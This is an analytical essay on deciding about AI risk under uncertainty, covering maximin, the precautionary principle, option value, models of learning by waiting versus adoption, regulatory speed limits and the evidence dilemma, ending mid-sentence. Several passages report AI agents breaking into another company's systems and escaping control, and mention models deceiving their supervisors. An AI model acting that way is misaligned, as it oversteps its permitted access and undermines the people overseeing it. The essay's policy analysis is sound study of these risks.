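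AI can plausibly meet most of these conditions. The experts' estimates are too far apart to be reliable, almost everyone would find human extinction unacceptable, and the break-in at Hugging Face showed that a leading developer can lose control of its systems. The second condition is the hardest to meet. Sunstein warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also sacrifice "extraordinary gains" in health, safety and wealth. If Bostrom is even roughly right about what superintelligence could do for medicine, those gains matter enormously to someone with a fatal disease.

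The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition differently. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thinks it covers outcomes so bad that no gain could outweigh them, so the size of the gains doesn't matter. Extinction may be such an outcome, but that needs an argument. Heart patients risk dying in surgery for the chance of a longer life, so death alone isn't such an outcome. A defender of Aldred's reading would have to explain why the loss of everyone, including future generations, can't be traded off in the same way.

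The condition also depends on how good life is without the gamble. In *The Black Hole Challenge*, the philosopher Christian Munthe (2019) imagines that everyone already lives to 300 and that a new technology might extend this to 400 or 500. Hardly any extra risk would seem worth taking. If the choice were between living to 30, 40 or 50, even the safest option would be poor, and people would have much more reason to gamble. Today, a healthy person in a rich country might find life without the gamble good enough, while someone who expects to die of malaria or cancer would not.

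A temporary halt comes closer to meeting the condition than a permanent one, because most people alive today would still receive the benefits later. But the people who died during the halt would get none of them and would have no assured minimum worth protecting.

Sunstein suggests a rougher test that still needs no probabilities. It compares how much a policy improves the worst case with how much people give up by choosing it. In the payoff table, moving from full speed to staging improves the worst outcome by 940 and gives up at most 20. Moving from staging to a halt improves it by only 60 and gives up as much as 80. So someone with no idea of the odds has a strong reason to reject full speed but little reason to insist on a halt. This conclusion depends on staging working as well as the table assumes. If staging reduced the loss in state C only to 900, a halt would improve the worst case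 by 900 and still give up at most 80.

History also gives a reason to be careful with maximin. Gardiner thought that genetically modified crops fitted his conditions, and the philosopher Jon Elster recommended maximin for nuclear power. Sunstein says both examples now look badly out of date. In each case the feared disaster got a lot of attention, and the benefits that people would have lost got too little.

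### Does precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein's best-known objection is to a very demanding version of the precautionary principle, which requires regulation whenever an activity might threaten health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. Almost any regulation also creates such a threat. Banning a drug, for example, may kill patients the drug would have saved. The principle therefore forbids both the drug and the ban, leaving no permitted option.

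Decision rules that don't use probabilities can lead to opposite choices, both of which can pass for "better safe than sorry". Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, describes a dying lake that iron acetate might save. The chemical would harm the animals that drink the water, and the lake might die anyway. Maximin rules out adding it, because the worst outcome is a dead lake and poisoned animals. Minimax regret supports adding it, because people would most regret letting the lake die when they could have saved it.

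Defenders reply that serious versions of the principle apply only to grave threats, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. This reply works well for asbestos, because restrictions could not have done nearly as much harm as the material did. It is less convincing for AI, which Munthe, in *The Price of Precaution*, lists among the technologies that people may need to prevent other extreme disasters. Halting AI could therefore be extremely dangerous too, for example if better AI would have stopped an engineered pandemic.

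The philosopher Daniel Steel deals with this by requiring precautions to be *proportional*, which he divides into two demands. *Consistency* means that a version of the principle must not forbid the precaution it recommends. *Efficiency* means choosing the least costly precaution that passes this test.

Suppose a government adopts the rule "stop anything that might conceivably kill everyone". The rule would stop AI, but it would also forbid stopping AI, since a halt might conceivably leave people defenseless against a pandemic. To avoid this inconsistency, the government could require better evidence, such as a detailed account of how the disaster would happen and signs of it in existing systems. The rule would be consistent if loss of control met that standard and death from a lack of AI did not. Critics of a halt could then offer evidence that the danger of going without AI also meets the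 standard.

Steel also looked at history to see whether governments more often act too late or too cautiously. He found that they often responded to early warnings far too late. Many supposed cases of excessive precaution had involved no regulation at all, and most of the rest were mild and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on American products containing the sweetener saccharin. This is good evidence that governments are usually too slow, but we can learn little from it about how much harm an AI halt would do, because a halt would be much more disruptive than a label.

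### The charge of incoherence

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that precautionary rules conflict with basic principles of rational choice. Stewart has since extended Peterson's results to cases where people can't compare every probability or every value.

To see one of the conflicts, suppose two AI policies each carry a 2% chance of extinction. The first has a 60% chance of curing most cancers and a 38% chance of achieving little, while the second has a 38% chance of curing most cancers and a 60% chance of achieving little. The precautionary rule in Stewart's first theorem compares policies by their chance of catastrophe, and when the chances are equal it rules out neither. But the first policy is plainly better, since it is more likely to cure most cancers and carries no extra risk. Anyone who accepts both the rule and this judgment contradicts themselves.

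The easiest response is to use the other outcomes to break ties, and Stewart accepts that supporters of precaution may want to do this. But his second theorem doesn't rely on ties. It assumes a weak form of what decision theorists call an Archimedean condition, which is roughly that better odds of something good can outweigh a small enough increase in the chance of catastrophe. People who think avoiding catastrophe must always come first can reject this condition, but they would then have to refuse any increase in the chance of extinction, however tiny, even in return for curing every disease.

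These results are a serious problem for anyone who would minimize the chance of catastrophe before considering anything else. They are much less of a problem for someone who wants companies to accept a modest loss of benefits for a large gain in safety. Stewart himself leaves room for precaution, provided it can be combined with trade-offs.

### What price is too high?

Munthe thinks Steel's requirement of efficiency leaves out the most important question, which is how much safety to seek. It only requires that people reach a given level of safety with as little sacrifice as possible. Munthe calls what people give up for safety the *price of precaution*, which includes money, lost benefits and any new dangers that the precaution creates.

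For ordinary dangers, officials can settle by convention how much study or prevention is enough. A drug regulator requires a certain number of trials and then decides, even though more trials would always reveal a little more. Munthe doubts that such a convention is as easy to justify when the possible harm is the end of humanity, because spending more on studying or preventing it still seems worthwhile no matter how much people have already spent. He compares existential risks to black holes that could swallow all our resources. Sunstein has a similar worry about maximin. A society that spent all it could on a few catastrophic dangers of unknown probability might have nothing left for terrible ones with a 90% chance of happening.

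Munthe once teased people who worry about existential risk by asking why they weren't all going to mass in case hell exists. Olle Häggström, the mathematician who criticized Bostrom's paper, answered that the evidence for hell is much weaker, and that most people who share his concerns want only a moderate effort against existential risks. Munthe replied that neither answer explains where to stop. The first leaves open how much evidence is enough, and the second doesn't justify moderation if the stakes are as large as its supporters believe. His challenge resembles Pascal's mugging, but it applies even when the danger is quite likely, because it concerns how much people should give up to reduce the danger.

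He suggests two possible limits. One is to look for a good enough option. Suppose ten options run from using a technology at once to never using it, with increasingly long periods of study in between. If the fifth would give people a sound basis for a decision, the first four are reckless, and those beyond the fifth need a much better justification than they otherwise would. He admits he can't yet say what makes an option good enough.

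The other limit is more practical, which is that people are reluctant to start a vague, open-ended project and reluctant to stop one they have started. So Munthe would have them decide in advance when a precaution will end. The point can be somewhat arbitrary, as long as it is reasonable. For AI, this would mean that a government announcing a pause should also announce which test results, or which date, would end it. That would reassure people who fear a permanent ban. But it would be risky if the date came before there was enough evidence, so a good exit rule would probably have to depend mainly on results.

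### Does international law already require precautions?

Druzin and colleagues make a two-part argument that international law already obliges governments to regulate AI.

The first part of the argument is that precaution has become a general principle of international law. It began in environmental treaties and spread to public health, chemicals and biotechnology. In 2011 an international tribunal on the law of the sea held that states must take precautions over seabed mining when there are "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the scientific evidence is insufficient. Druzin and colleagues think the warnings of leading AI researchers easily meet that standard.

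The second part relies on the right to life, which binds almost every country. States must not kill people arbitrarily, and they must also protect people from threats, including those from private companies. The UN Human Rights Committee says this duty covers "reasonably foreseeable threats", and it has endorsed a precautionary approach to environmental dangers. It considered a complaint about rising seas that might make islands uninhabitable in 10 to 15 years, but did not find that Australia had violated the islanders' right to life. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must assess the danger from AI and create laws to license and supervise it.

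Each part of Druzin and colleagues' argument can be challenged, and their own footnotes contain much of the evidence. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognized precaution as a general principle of law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that the principle applied only to the environment. The European Court of Human Rights has sometimes required a "real and immediate risk" to life before a state has to act, and an uncertain danger from future AI might not qualify. Druzin and colleagues answer that this test suits threats to particular individuals, and that the court has demanded more of states when dealing with dangerous activities such as waste sites and reservoirs. That is reasonable, but in those cases people already understood how the activity could kill.

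Their boldest proposal is that states should keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand the possible harm, including any existential threat. Taken literally, this would block almost every new model. It also has the least legal support. They concede that too few states accept a reversed burden of proof, and the International Court of Justice declined in 2010 to read one into a treaty between Argentina and Uruguay.

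A more modest duty to regulate is easier to defend, but it leaves governments a lot of discretion. Courts usually let states choose how to protect life, so a government could meet the duty by setting up a licensing system and never consider a halt. It could also cite the right to life in favor of AI. Druzin and colleagues mention a UNESCO recommendation that encourages states to use AI to improve health and protect the right to life.

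## Is more learned by holding back or by going ahead?

A government without reliable odds for a danger can try to get them before committing itself. It can hold AI back while researchers study it (learning by waiting), or allow wider use and watch for harm (learning by doing). Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s, at first in relation to forests.

### The value of an open choice

Suppose a government can turn a forest into farmland now, or leave it standing and decide in ten years. Once the forest is cleared, nobody can bring it back. The farms would be worth 40 in the first decade and 60 after that, so 100 in all. The forest would be worth 30 in the first decade and probably only 10 after that, but there is a 20% chance that botanists will find a medicinal plant in it, which would raise its later value to 200.

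A hasty official works with averages. The forest's later value averages 48, less than the farms' 60, so the official assumes the trees will be felled in ten years anyway. Felling them then would bring 30 + 60 = 90, and felling them now brings 100, so the official decides to fell them now.

But in ten years the botanists will have finished their work. If they find the plant, the government can keep the forest, and if they don't, it can still fell it. Waiting is therefore worth

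30 + 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 60 = 118

which beats 100. The official undervalued waiting by 28, and this is the *option value* of leaving the forest alone.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced the idea. The French economist Claude Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the same result in the same year, with the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. In symbols, if K is the later value of keeping the forest, F is the later value of felling it, and E stands for an average over the possible outcomes,

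option value = E[max(K, F)] − max(E[K], E[F])

The first term applies to someone who learns before choosing, and the second to someone who learns only afterward. Fisher (1997) points out in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the difference can't be negative, because a person with more information can always make the choice they would have made without it. The difference also doesn't depend on being averse to risk. Maximin and similar rules favor caution because they focus on bad outcomes or bad odds, but the forest example uses only ordinary averages.

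An irreversible step can still be the right one. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explain this in *Quasi-Option Value*, replying to a critic who had confused option value with the whole case for preservation. If the chance of finding the plant were 5% instead of 20%, the option value would be 7, but waiting would be worth 97, less than felling the trees at once, so the government should fell them. The two choices are worth the same when the chance is about 7%.

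Nobody has measured the option value of holding AI back, and measurements in other fields vary widely. The OECD chapter *Quasi-option value* describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over three-quarters of what they would pay for the cleanup.

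Option value can also count against caution. The chapter notes that money spent on controlling global warming may be as hard to recover as a stable climate. A pause in AI development that became permanent would also close off choices. Option value is therefore another reason to follow Munthe's suggestion of deciding in advance how a pause would end.

### Why more learning can mean less caution

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, showed that expecting to learn more about a danger is not always a reason to be more careful in the meantime, though it may seem to be. They compared how much two societies should use today of a useful substance whose harm builds up with use, as carbon dioxide's does. Both societies face the same danger, but one expects research to reveal how harmful the substance is and the other expects to learn nothing.

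The society that expects to learn will adapt its later use to the results, so it will be better off on average. That is a reason to be less careful now, just as someone who expects an inheritance can afford to save less. But its future is also less predictable, because it will use a lot after good news and very little after bad news, and that unpredictability is a reason to be more careful now.

Gollier and his coauthors found that the second effect outweighs the first only if people's *prudence* is more than twice their *risk aversion*. Prudence measures how strongly an uncertain future makes people save. With the utility functions economists use most often, this means relative risk aversion must be below 1. At 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, and above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before.

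Estimates of this number run from 0.1 to 100, so it is far from clear that the condition holds. In simulations by Gollier and colleagues with a value of 0.5, better information cut the best level of early use from 10 to 4, and to below 2 if people couldn't remove what had built up. With a value of 2, better information raised the best level of early use when people could remove what had built up. When they couldn't, the best level fell slightly at first, then rose as information improved further.

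When risk aversion is above 1, the prospect of learning more can be a reason to take more risk today. Yet some arguments for caution assume risk aversion in that range, including Growiec and Prettner's lower limits on acceptable extinction risk.

The result weakens the case for caution about AI less than it may seem to, because the model assumes that harm grows smoothly with use and that people can make up for heavy use today by cutting back tomorrow. Those assumptions fit pollution much better than a loss of control, after which people may have no chance to cut back. Irreversibility on its own always favored caution in the model, and the result against caution came from the other effects. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the Arrow–Fisher result holds more widely than economists had recognized, though it fails when people have a strong enough preference for steady consumption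 over time. It is most secure when the choice is all or nothing, as with the forest.

### If time reveals the danger

The best-known application to AI is *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman. In their model, every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back.

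People learn about the danger simply because time passes. If a disaster is coming, it has the same chance of arriving in any year, so each quiet year makes it a little less likely that one is coming at all. Let p₀ be the initial probability of a disaster and a the yearly rate at which it would arrive. After t quiet years, the probability is

p₀e^(−at) / (p₀e^(−at) + 1 − p₀)

In the main example, p₀ is 20% and a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years to arrive on average. The probability then falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40.

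A sector should switch when the yearly gain exceeds the yearly expected loss. The expected loss is the product of the chance that a disaster is coming, the rate at which it would arrive, the chance that the sector would be stuck, and the size of the loss. The first three come to 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5% a year at the start. The size of the loss can be very large, because a stuck sector suffers the damage forever and the damage grows with the technology. In the most dangerous sectors, the loss is worth about 336 years of current output. So the safest sectors should switch first, and the others should follow as people become more confident, slowly at first and then faster. On these assumptions, the whole economy should take about 40 years to switch.

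If the new technology improves faster, people should adopt it more slowly. When its growth rate rises from 2.6% to 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. This is partly because more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so the loss in the most dangerous sectors rises to about 2,050 years of output. Faster growth also puts most of the benefits further in the future, so a delay of a few years gives up only a small part of them.

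This is nearly the opposite of Growiec and Prettner's result, in which the planner accepted a 99% risk of extinction for the sake of an infinitely good future. Their planner could only accept or reject the gamble, while Acemoglu and Lensman's can delay it. The better the future might be, the more reason there is to wait rather than risk ruining it by rushing.

But the slow schedules depend heavily on some assumptions. The discount rate is 4%, barely above the faster growth rate, so damage in the distant future counts almost as much as damage now. If people could repair the damage within a few decades, they could adopt much sooner. The model can't handle growth above the discount rate, so it excludes the 30% a year that some people expect from AI. When the damage in a sector is smaller than the output the technology produces there, faster growth justifies faster adoption after all.

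In the model, the technology also improves at the same rate however few people use it. Real AI companies fund research partly from revenue, so slow adoption would probably slow development too. Someone worried about losing control may welcome this, but it gives delay a bigger downside than it has in the model.

Acemoglu and Lensman's most controversial assumption is that people learn nothing extra from wider use. They defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognize many misuses before a technology is widespread. They admit that people might learn something from early adoption, or that it might add to the danger, but leave both possibilities to later work.

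### If use reveals the danger

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, built a two-period model in which people learn about AI's harms only by using it (*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, 2024). Suppose full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but there is a 20% chance that AI is harmful, in which case full use also does damage of 4 in each period. Partial use scales both down, and the second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first.

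On average, full use is worth 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2 per period. If people could never learn anything, they would adopt AI fully in both periods, for a total value of 0.38.

Now suppose that use can reveal harm. If AI is harmful, the chance that people notice in the first period equals the share of full use they have adopted, so full adoption reveals harm for certain and no adoption reveals nothing. If people can reverse their decision, full adoption is clearly best. They get 0.2 in the first period and then continue only if AI is safe, for a total of

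0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.92

Staying out in the first period would bring only 0.18. Even people who expected AI to do more harm than good might adopt it fully to find out. Without learning, they should refuse if the chance of harm is above 25%. With learning, they should go ahead up to about 39%. (The formula printed in the January 2024 draft gives 61%, apparently because of a misplaced sign. The figures here come from the model's basic equations.)

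If adoption is irreversible, people who find out that AI is harmful can stop expanding its use but can't reduce it. When they adopt a share x in the first period, the total expected value is

0.2 × (x + 0.9) + 0.54 × x × (1 − x)

The first term is what people would get without learning, and the second is the value of what they learn. If the danger is real, they notice it with probability x, and the discovery protects only the share 1 − x that they haven't yet adopted. The 0.54 is the 20% chance of harm, times the net loss of 3 avoided, times the discount factor of 0.9. People learn too little when adoption is very low, and when it is very high they learn a lot but too late to use it.

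The total peaks at 0.43, when x is about 69%. So irreversibility makes people more careful than they would be without learning, as Arrow and Fisher would expect, but not very careful.

Learning by doing can also lead pessimists to adopt more AI. At a 28% chance of harm, full use loses money on average, so people who couldn't learn from using AI would adopt none. People who can learn should adopt about 42%, even though they can't reverse it, because the chance of discovering that AI is safe is worth the expected loss.

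Gans contrasts this with what he calls lab learning, in which researchers discover a real danger with a fixed probability s, no matter how little people use AI. If adoption is irreversible, holding back for the first period is worth 0.18 + 0.54s, while full adoption is still worth 0.38. Holding back is therefore better when s is above about 37%, and otherwise it is better to adopt fully at once.

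| | Learning by doing | Learning by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| **Reversible adoption** | Adopt fully | Adopt fully |
| **Irreversible adoption** | Adopt about 69% | Hold back if the wait would reveal a real danger more than about 37% of the time; otherwise adopt fully |

People disagree about AI adoption partly because they worry about different dangers. Gans argues that laboratory tests are poor at finding harms that depend on how people respond. For example, a new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial but change people's behavior once everyone uses it. Conversely, AI that demotivates students by making assessment harder might later give them better ways to learn. Long study before release could reveal very little about harms like these. In the version published a year later, Gans (2025) still concludes that learning by doing generally favors faster adoption.

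But he doesn't offer this as an answer to fears of extinction. His model concerns harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and he sets catastrophic risk apart as a worry about future general intelligence rather than current AI. Using his result to argue against a pause in the development of superintelligence means applying it to a danger he left out.

### How much use does it take?

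Fisher and Hanemann drew the same distinction in 1985, calling the two kinds of learning "independent" and "dependent". An oil company must drill some wells to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, but biologists can find out whether a forest's plants have medical uses without cutting the forest down. Fisher and Hanemann thought that most environmental decisions were more like the forest example.

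How much development people need before they learn anything matters a great deal in Gans's model, where 10% adoption gives only a 10% chance of noticing a real danger. If a 10% trial would instead reveal the danger for certain, the best level of irreversible adoption falls from 69% to 10%, and the expected value rises from 0.43 to 0.69. People would still be learning by doing, but few would call this policy acceleration.

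So the need for real-world evidence may only be a reason to run a good trial, not to go fast. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles propose a similar approach in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A regulator first decides whether to release an algorithm immediately or test it in a *sandbox*, a restricted setting where it can do limited harm. After a test, the regulator decides whether to release it to the public or withdraw it. Gans takes a similar view in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), where he opposed a pause but called for more small-scale experiments to find harms while people could still limit the damage.

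Small trials are poor at finding harms that appear only at scale. An AI adviser may help each of a thousand people make better decisions, yet lead a billion people to make the same mistake on the same day. If a harm appears only after many people have used a system for years, a trial would have to be both large and long to find it.

### A speed limit for technology

Real companies and regulators learn from holding back and from going ahead at the same time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and can never scale back down. The level could stand for the size of an AI system or how widely people use it. A higher level is better for society if the technology is good and worse if it is bad. Both a higher level and the passage of time can reveal which it is, and new information can change what earlier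 results meant.

The regulator's job is hard because the company may know more about the technology than the regulator does, and is more eager to take risks than society is. The company is more eager because it may not have to pay for all the harm it does to others, or may collect an unusually large share of the gains if things go well.

The regulator could respond with taxes, a permanent ceiling, or more complicated schemes. Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, also at MIT, study an *adaptive speed limit*, a maximum level for each period that the regulator updates as it learns. The regulator sets the limit by working out how fast it would go if it ran the technology itself with only its own information.

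Suppose, in a simplified example based on Gans's irreversible case, that waiting one period has a 40% chance of revealing a real danger, and that use gives a separate chance of noticing it, equal to the share adopted. A regulator in charge of the technology would adopt about 48% in the first period. In the second, it would go to 100% if no sign of harm had appeared and stay at 48% otherwise. The speed limit in each period is therefore the share the regulator would choose. A company that had to pay for only half the damage would prefer 100% immediately, so it would adopt as much as the limit allowed.

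The first theorem is that no other tax or rule can give society a better guarantee than this speed limit. Under it, society does at least as well as it would if the regulator ran the technology itself, whatever the company privately learns and however willing it is to take risks (within the model's assumptions).

Because the company likes risk more than society does, it would choose to stay below the limit only if it had learned something that would make society want to slow down too. Society then gains from the company's private knowledge. If the company knows nothing extra, nobody could have improved on the regulator's own plan. The drawback of the guarantee is that a company that privately discovers its technology is safe still has to wait until the regulator finds out as well.

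The second theorem is about whether a regulator will stick to its policy. A government might announce a policy and then want to replace it halfway through, and a company that expected this could change its behavior to influence the replacement. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a policy *time-consistent* if the regulator would never later find another that is at least as good in every case and better in some. When the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy that gives the best guarantee. Time-consistency is useful in AI regulation because governments change every few years and can't easily bind their successors.

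Even with the guarantee, the regulator prepares for the worst only about the company's motives and private knowledge. To decide how fast it would go itself, it has to estimate how likely the technology is to be dangerous and roughly how quickly evidence will arrive. If one regulator started with Irving's 50% and another with the skeptics' 0.12%, both could follow the theorem and set very different limits.

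Other assumptions in the model may fail too. It has only one company, with no rival abroad, and a regulator that can measure the level accurately and enforce the limit perfectly. It also treats the technology as either good or bad, whereas real AI can cure diseases and help terrorists at the same time. A company that feared lawsuits more than it valued profits might be less willing to take risks than society, and a speed limit would not make it move faster.

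Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how anyone would enforce it. Writing in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they thought the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, because people had since learned a great deal from bigger systems without significant harm. A supporter of speed limits can therefore believe that the right limit is sometimes too high to slow anyone down.

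The speed limit keeps its advantages if safety research can also make the technology less dangerous, which is the benefit that justifies Bostrom's waiting times. The regulator then has another reason to go slowly at first.

### When the first clear signal is the catastrophe

In Gans's model, people survive the harm they see in the first period, so they can learn from it and make a better choice in the second. If a loss of control killed everyone, people might discover the danger only when the disaster happened, and nobody would be left to make a second choice.

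Learning by doing has no value if the catastrophe it risks would make every later option worthless. Information is worth having only if it could change a decision that still matters, and after such a catastrophe no decision does. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, people carry on, but they could have planned for that case in advance, so they gain nothing by waiting to see the result before deciding.

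Surviving earlier steps in AI development is some evidence that later ones are safe, but it can be misleading. Suppose there are ten steps from today's AI to far more capable systems, with a 20% chance that exactly one of them is fatal. The fatal step is equally likely to be any of the ten, and there is no warning. The first step therefore carries a 2% risk. After nine safe steps, the chance that a fatal step lies ahead has fallen from 20% to 2.4%, and people would probably feel much safer. But all of that remaining risk falls on the tenth step, which makes it slightly more dangerous than the first step was.

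In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, by contrast, each year without a disaster lowers the estimated risk for the next, because the disaster would have been just as likely in any earlier year. A danger that begins only when AI can defeat its human supervisors could not have caused a disaster earlier, so the quiet years are weak evidence about it. Weaker systems might still provide some other warning that people survive, which would make experiments on those systems very valuable.

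Being unable to learn by doing is not enough to justify a halt. In Gans's example, people who couldn't learn anything adopted AI fully, because on average it did more good than harm. Someone who thinks the danger is tiny can still want to go ahead, but they can't argue that going ahead is the way to find out whether they are right.

Waiting is different, because people are still alive when they get the results. The break-even rule applies to it as to any other precaution, with r as the chance that the wait reveals a real danger and people act on it. A one-year delay saves lives on average if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points, even if every death that year is counted against it. For that, r would have to be about 15% if the risk is 5%, but about 76% if the risk is 1%, and 76% is a lot to expect from a year of research.

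## Would strong evidence arrive in time?

Waiting for evidence makes sense only if the evidence comes while people can still act on it. Irving expects the main disputes about AI to outlast the chance to change course. Formal models of learning simply assume a rate at which evidence arrives. Many scholars and politicians worry more about governments acting on guesses than about evidence coming too late.

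### The case for waiting

People who write rules early have to guess which harms to prevent. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a model that could write fairly coherent paragraphs, fearing people would use it to mass-produce fake news. It released the model nine months later, having found no strong evidence of misuse. A law written that spring would probably have targeted fake articles. It would have done nothing about AI agents breaking into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did seven years later.

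Rules can also become outdated while they are still in force. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about any model whose training took more than a hundred trillion trillion calculations. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 more of the improvement in AI has come from work done after the initial training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. The size of the training run is therefore a weaker guide to a model's abilities than it used to be. President Trump cancelled Biden's order in January 2025, but a statute would have been harder to remove. Large companies can even come to support a pointless rule if the paperwork keeps out smaller rivals.

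The benefits that a mistaken rule prevents are easy to overlook, because patients can't complain about a drug that nobody discovered.

When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he said that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, collect this and similar statements to argue against them. The investor Martin Casado, for example, wants regulators to first understand AI's *marginal risk*, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. A chatbot that explains how to grow a pathogen adds little danger if a search engine finds the same instructions. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors made the argument more carefully in 2024, writing that policymakers should hold evidence of the risks to a high standard if they pursue "highly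 committal" policy.

Waiting for strong evidence still leaves room for cheap measures that governments can easily reverse. Many advocates of waiting want governments to encourage testing before release, monitor harm afterward and protect independent researchers from lawsuits. They also like "if-then" rules, in which officials decide in advance what they will do if a particular kind of evidence appears. People can support the same rule even if they disagree about whether the evidence will ever appear. A thoughtful advocate of waiting would therefore look hard for evidence, and hold back only the expensive or permanent measures until solid evidence justified them.

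### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Reports attribute the evidence dilemma to the fact that AI can improve quickly, while evidence about its dangers takes time to collect. The first report, in January 2025, warned that early measures may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, and that waiting may leave society unprepared or make it too late to prevent the harm. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues warn more strongly against acting early, saying it can entrench measures that don't work, or even do harm.

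The dilemma is worse for some dangers than for others. Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence robust for harms from AI-generated media and for weaknesses in cybersecurity. For dangers from future capabilities, researchers have to rely on models, laboratory studies and theory. A government that demanded the same standard of evidence for every danger would act on scams long before it acted on loss of control, even if loss of control mattered far more.

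Large reviews are also slow. The 2026 edition came out in February and covers evidence published before December 2025. In it, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape everyone's control and leave people no clear way to regain it. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. People did regain control, so the statement may still have been right. But a review on this timetable can't include evidence about a model that a company finished training last month.

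### When demands for proof get in the way

Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is indispensable, but they argue that companies hold much of it, so a government that needs evidence before it can require disclosure may never get any. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes sent its users angry messages and threats. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause.

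Companies also have reasons not to look for dangers. Lawyers commonly advise them to be careful about describing dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer can show the documents to a jury. A company that investigates a danger thoroughly may therefore be worse off in court than one that never checked, unless the law requires every company to check.

The tobacco industry is the best-known example of an industry exploiting demands for proof. In 1965, a year after the Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues print the doctor's words beside a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047, and invite readers to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who had helped the company play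 down the danger but later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

But in 1965 the evidence existed and the industry was denying it. Nobody has such data about AI more capable than people, so someone who asks for more evidence may be right that there isn't much. Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had business ties that it didn't disclose, including a senior post at Meta. Those ties are a good reason to read the article carefully, but they don't refute its argument.

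Casper and colleagues propose separating *substantive* rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from *process* rules, which limit how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. Ignorance about AI's dangers can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because they produce information. Casper and colleagues list fifteen such measures, including registration of advanced models, risk assessments by outsiders, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they found that the United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute for AI safety.

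They also defend thresholds based on computing power, at least for process rules. They argue that a badly chosen threshold does little harm because it just makes some companies fill in forms unnecessarily. This understates the harm, since a bad threshold can also miss a dangerous model. Still, a flawed registration rule does much less damage than a flawed ban.

Supporters of evidence-based policy want much of the same testing and disclosure as supporters of precaution. The harder disagreement is about what developers should be allowed to do while the evidence is being gathered. If a dangerous system is a year away and a reporting rule takes two years to produce useful data, the rule will not help on its own.

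Disclosure also can't help if nobody has done the research. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI might try to undermine human control, and that companies' safety claims are too vague for an auditor to confirm or disprove. Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in for METR, wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more evidence and publish as much of it as possible so that independent scientists can judge it. These scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like anyone else, but have less to gain from speed than the companies' employees.

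### DeepMind's middle position

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind argued that developers should prepare for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole before anyone observes them, rather than fix problems as they appear. To avoid preparing for everything imaginable, DeepMind would put off dangers that depend on capabilities far beyond those of today's systems. For example, a company might work now on catching models that deceive their supervisors, but wait to prepare for AI that can build its own chip factories.

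This is a sensible use of scarce researchers, and it lets people keep the benefits of AI while they prepare. But somebody has to know which capabilities are distant. In June 2026, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 did so well that METR would have needed more hard tasks than it had ready to find that limit through testing alone. METR did see the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success, and judged that it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

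Evaluators who can't tell how far a model's abilities extend today will struggle to certify that another ability is years away. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibility that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". If that happened, a danger that had seemed distant could arrive with the next model.

### How many safe trials are enough?

Even for an existing model, tests can't easily show that a serious failure is very rare. Suppose a system fails with probability p each time it performs a task, and testers try it n times without a failure. The chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, they can rule out any value of p that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The limit is where

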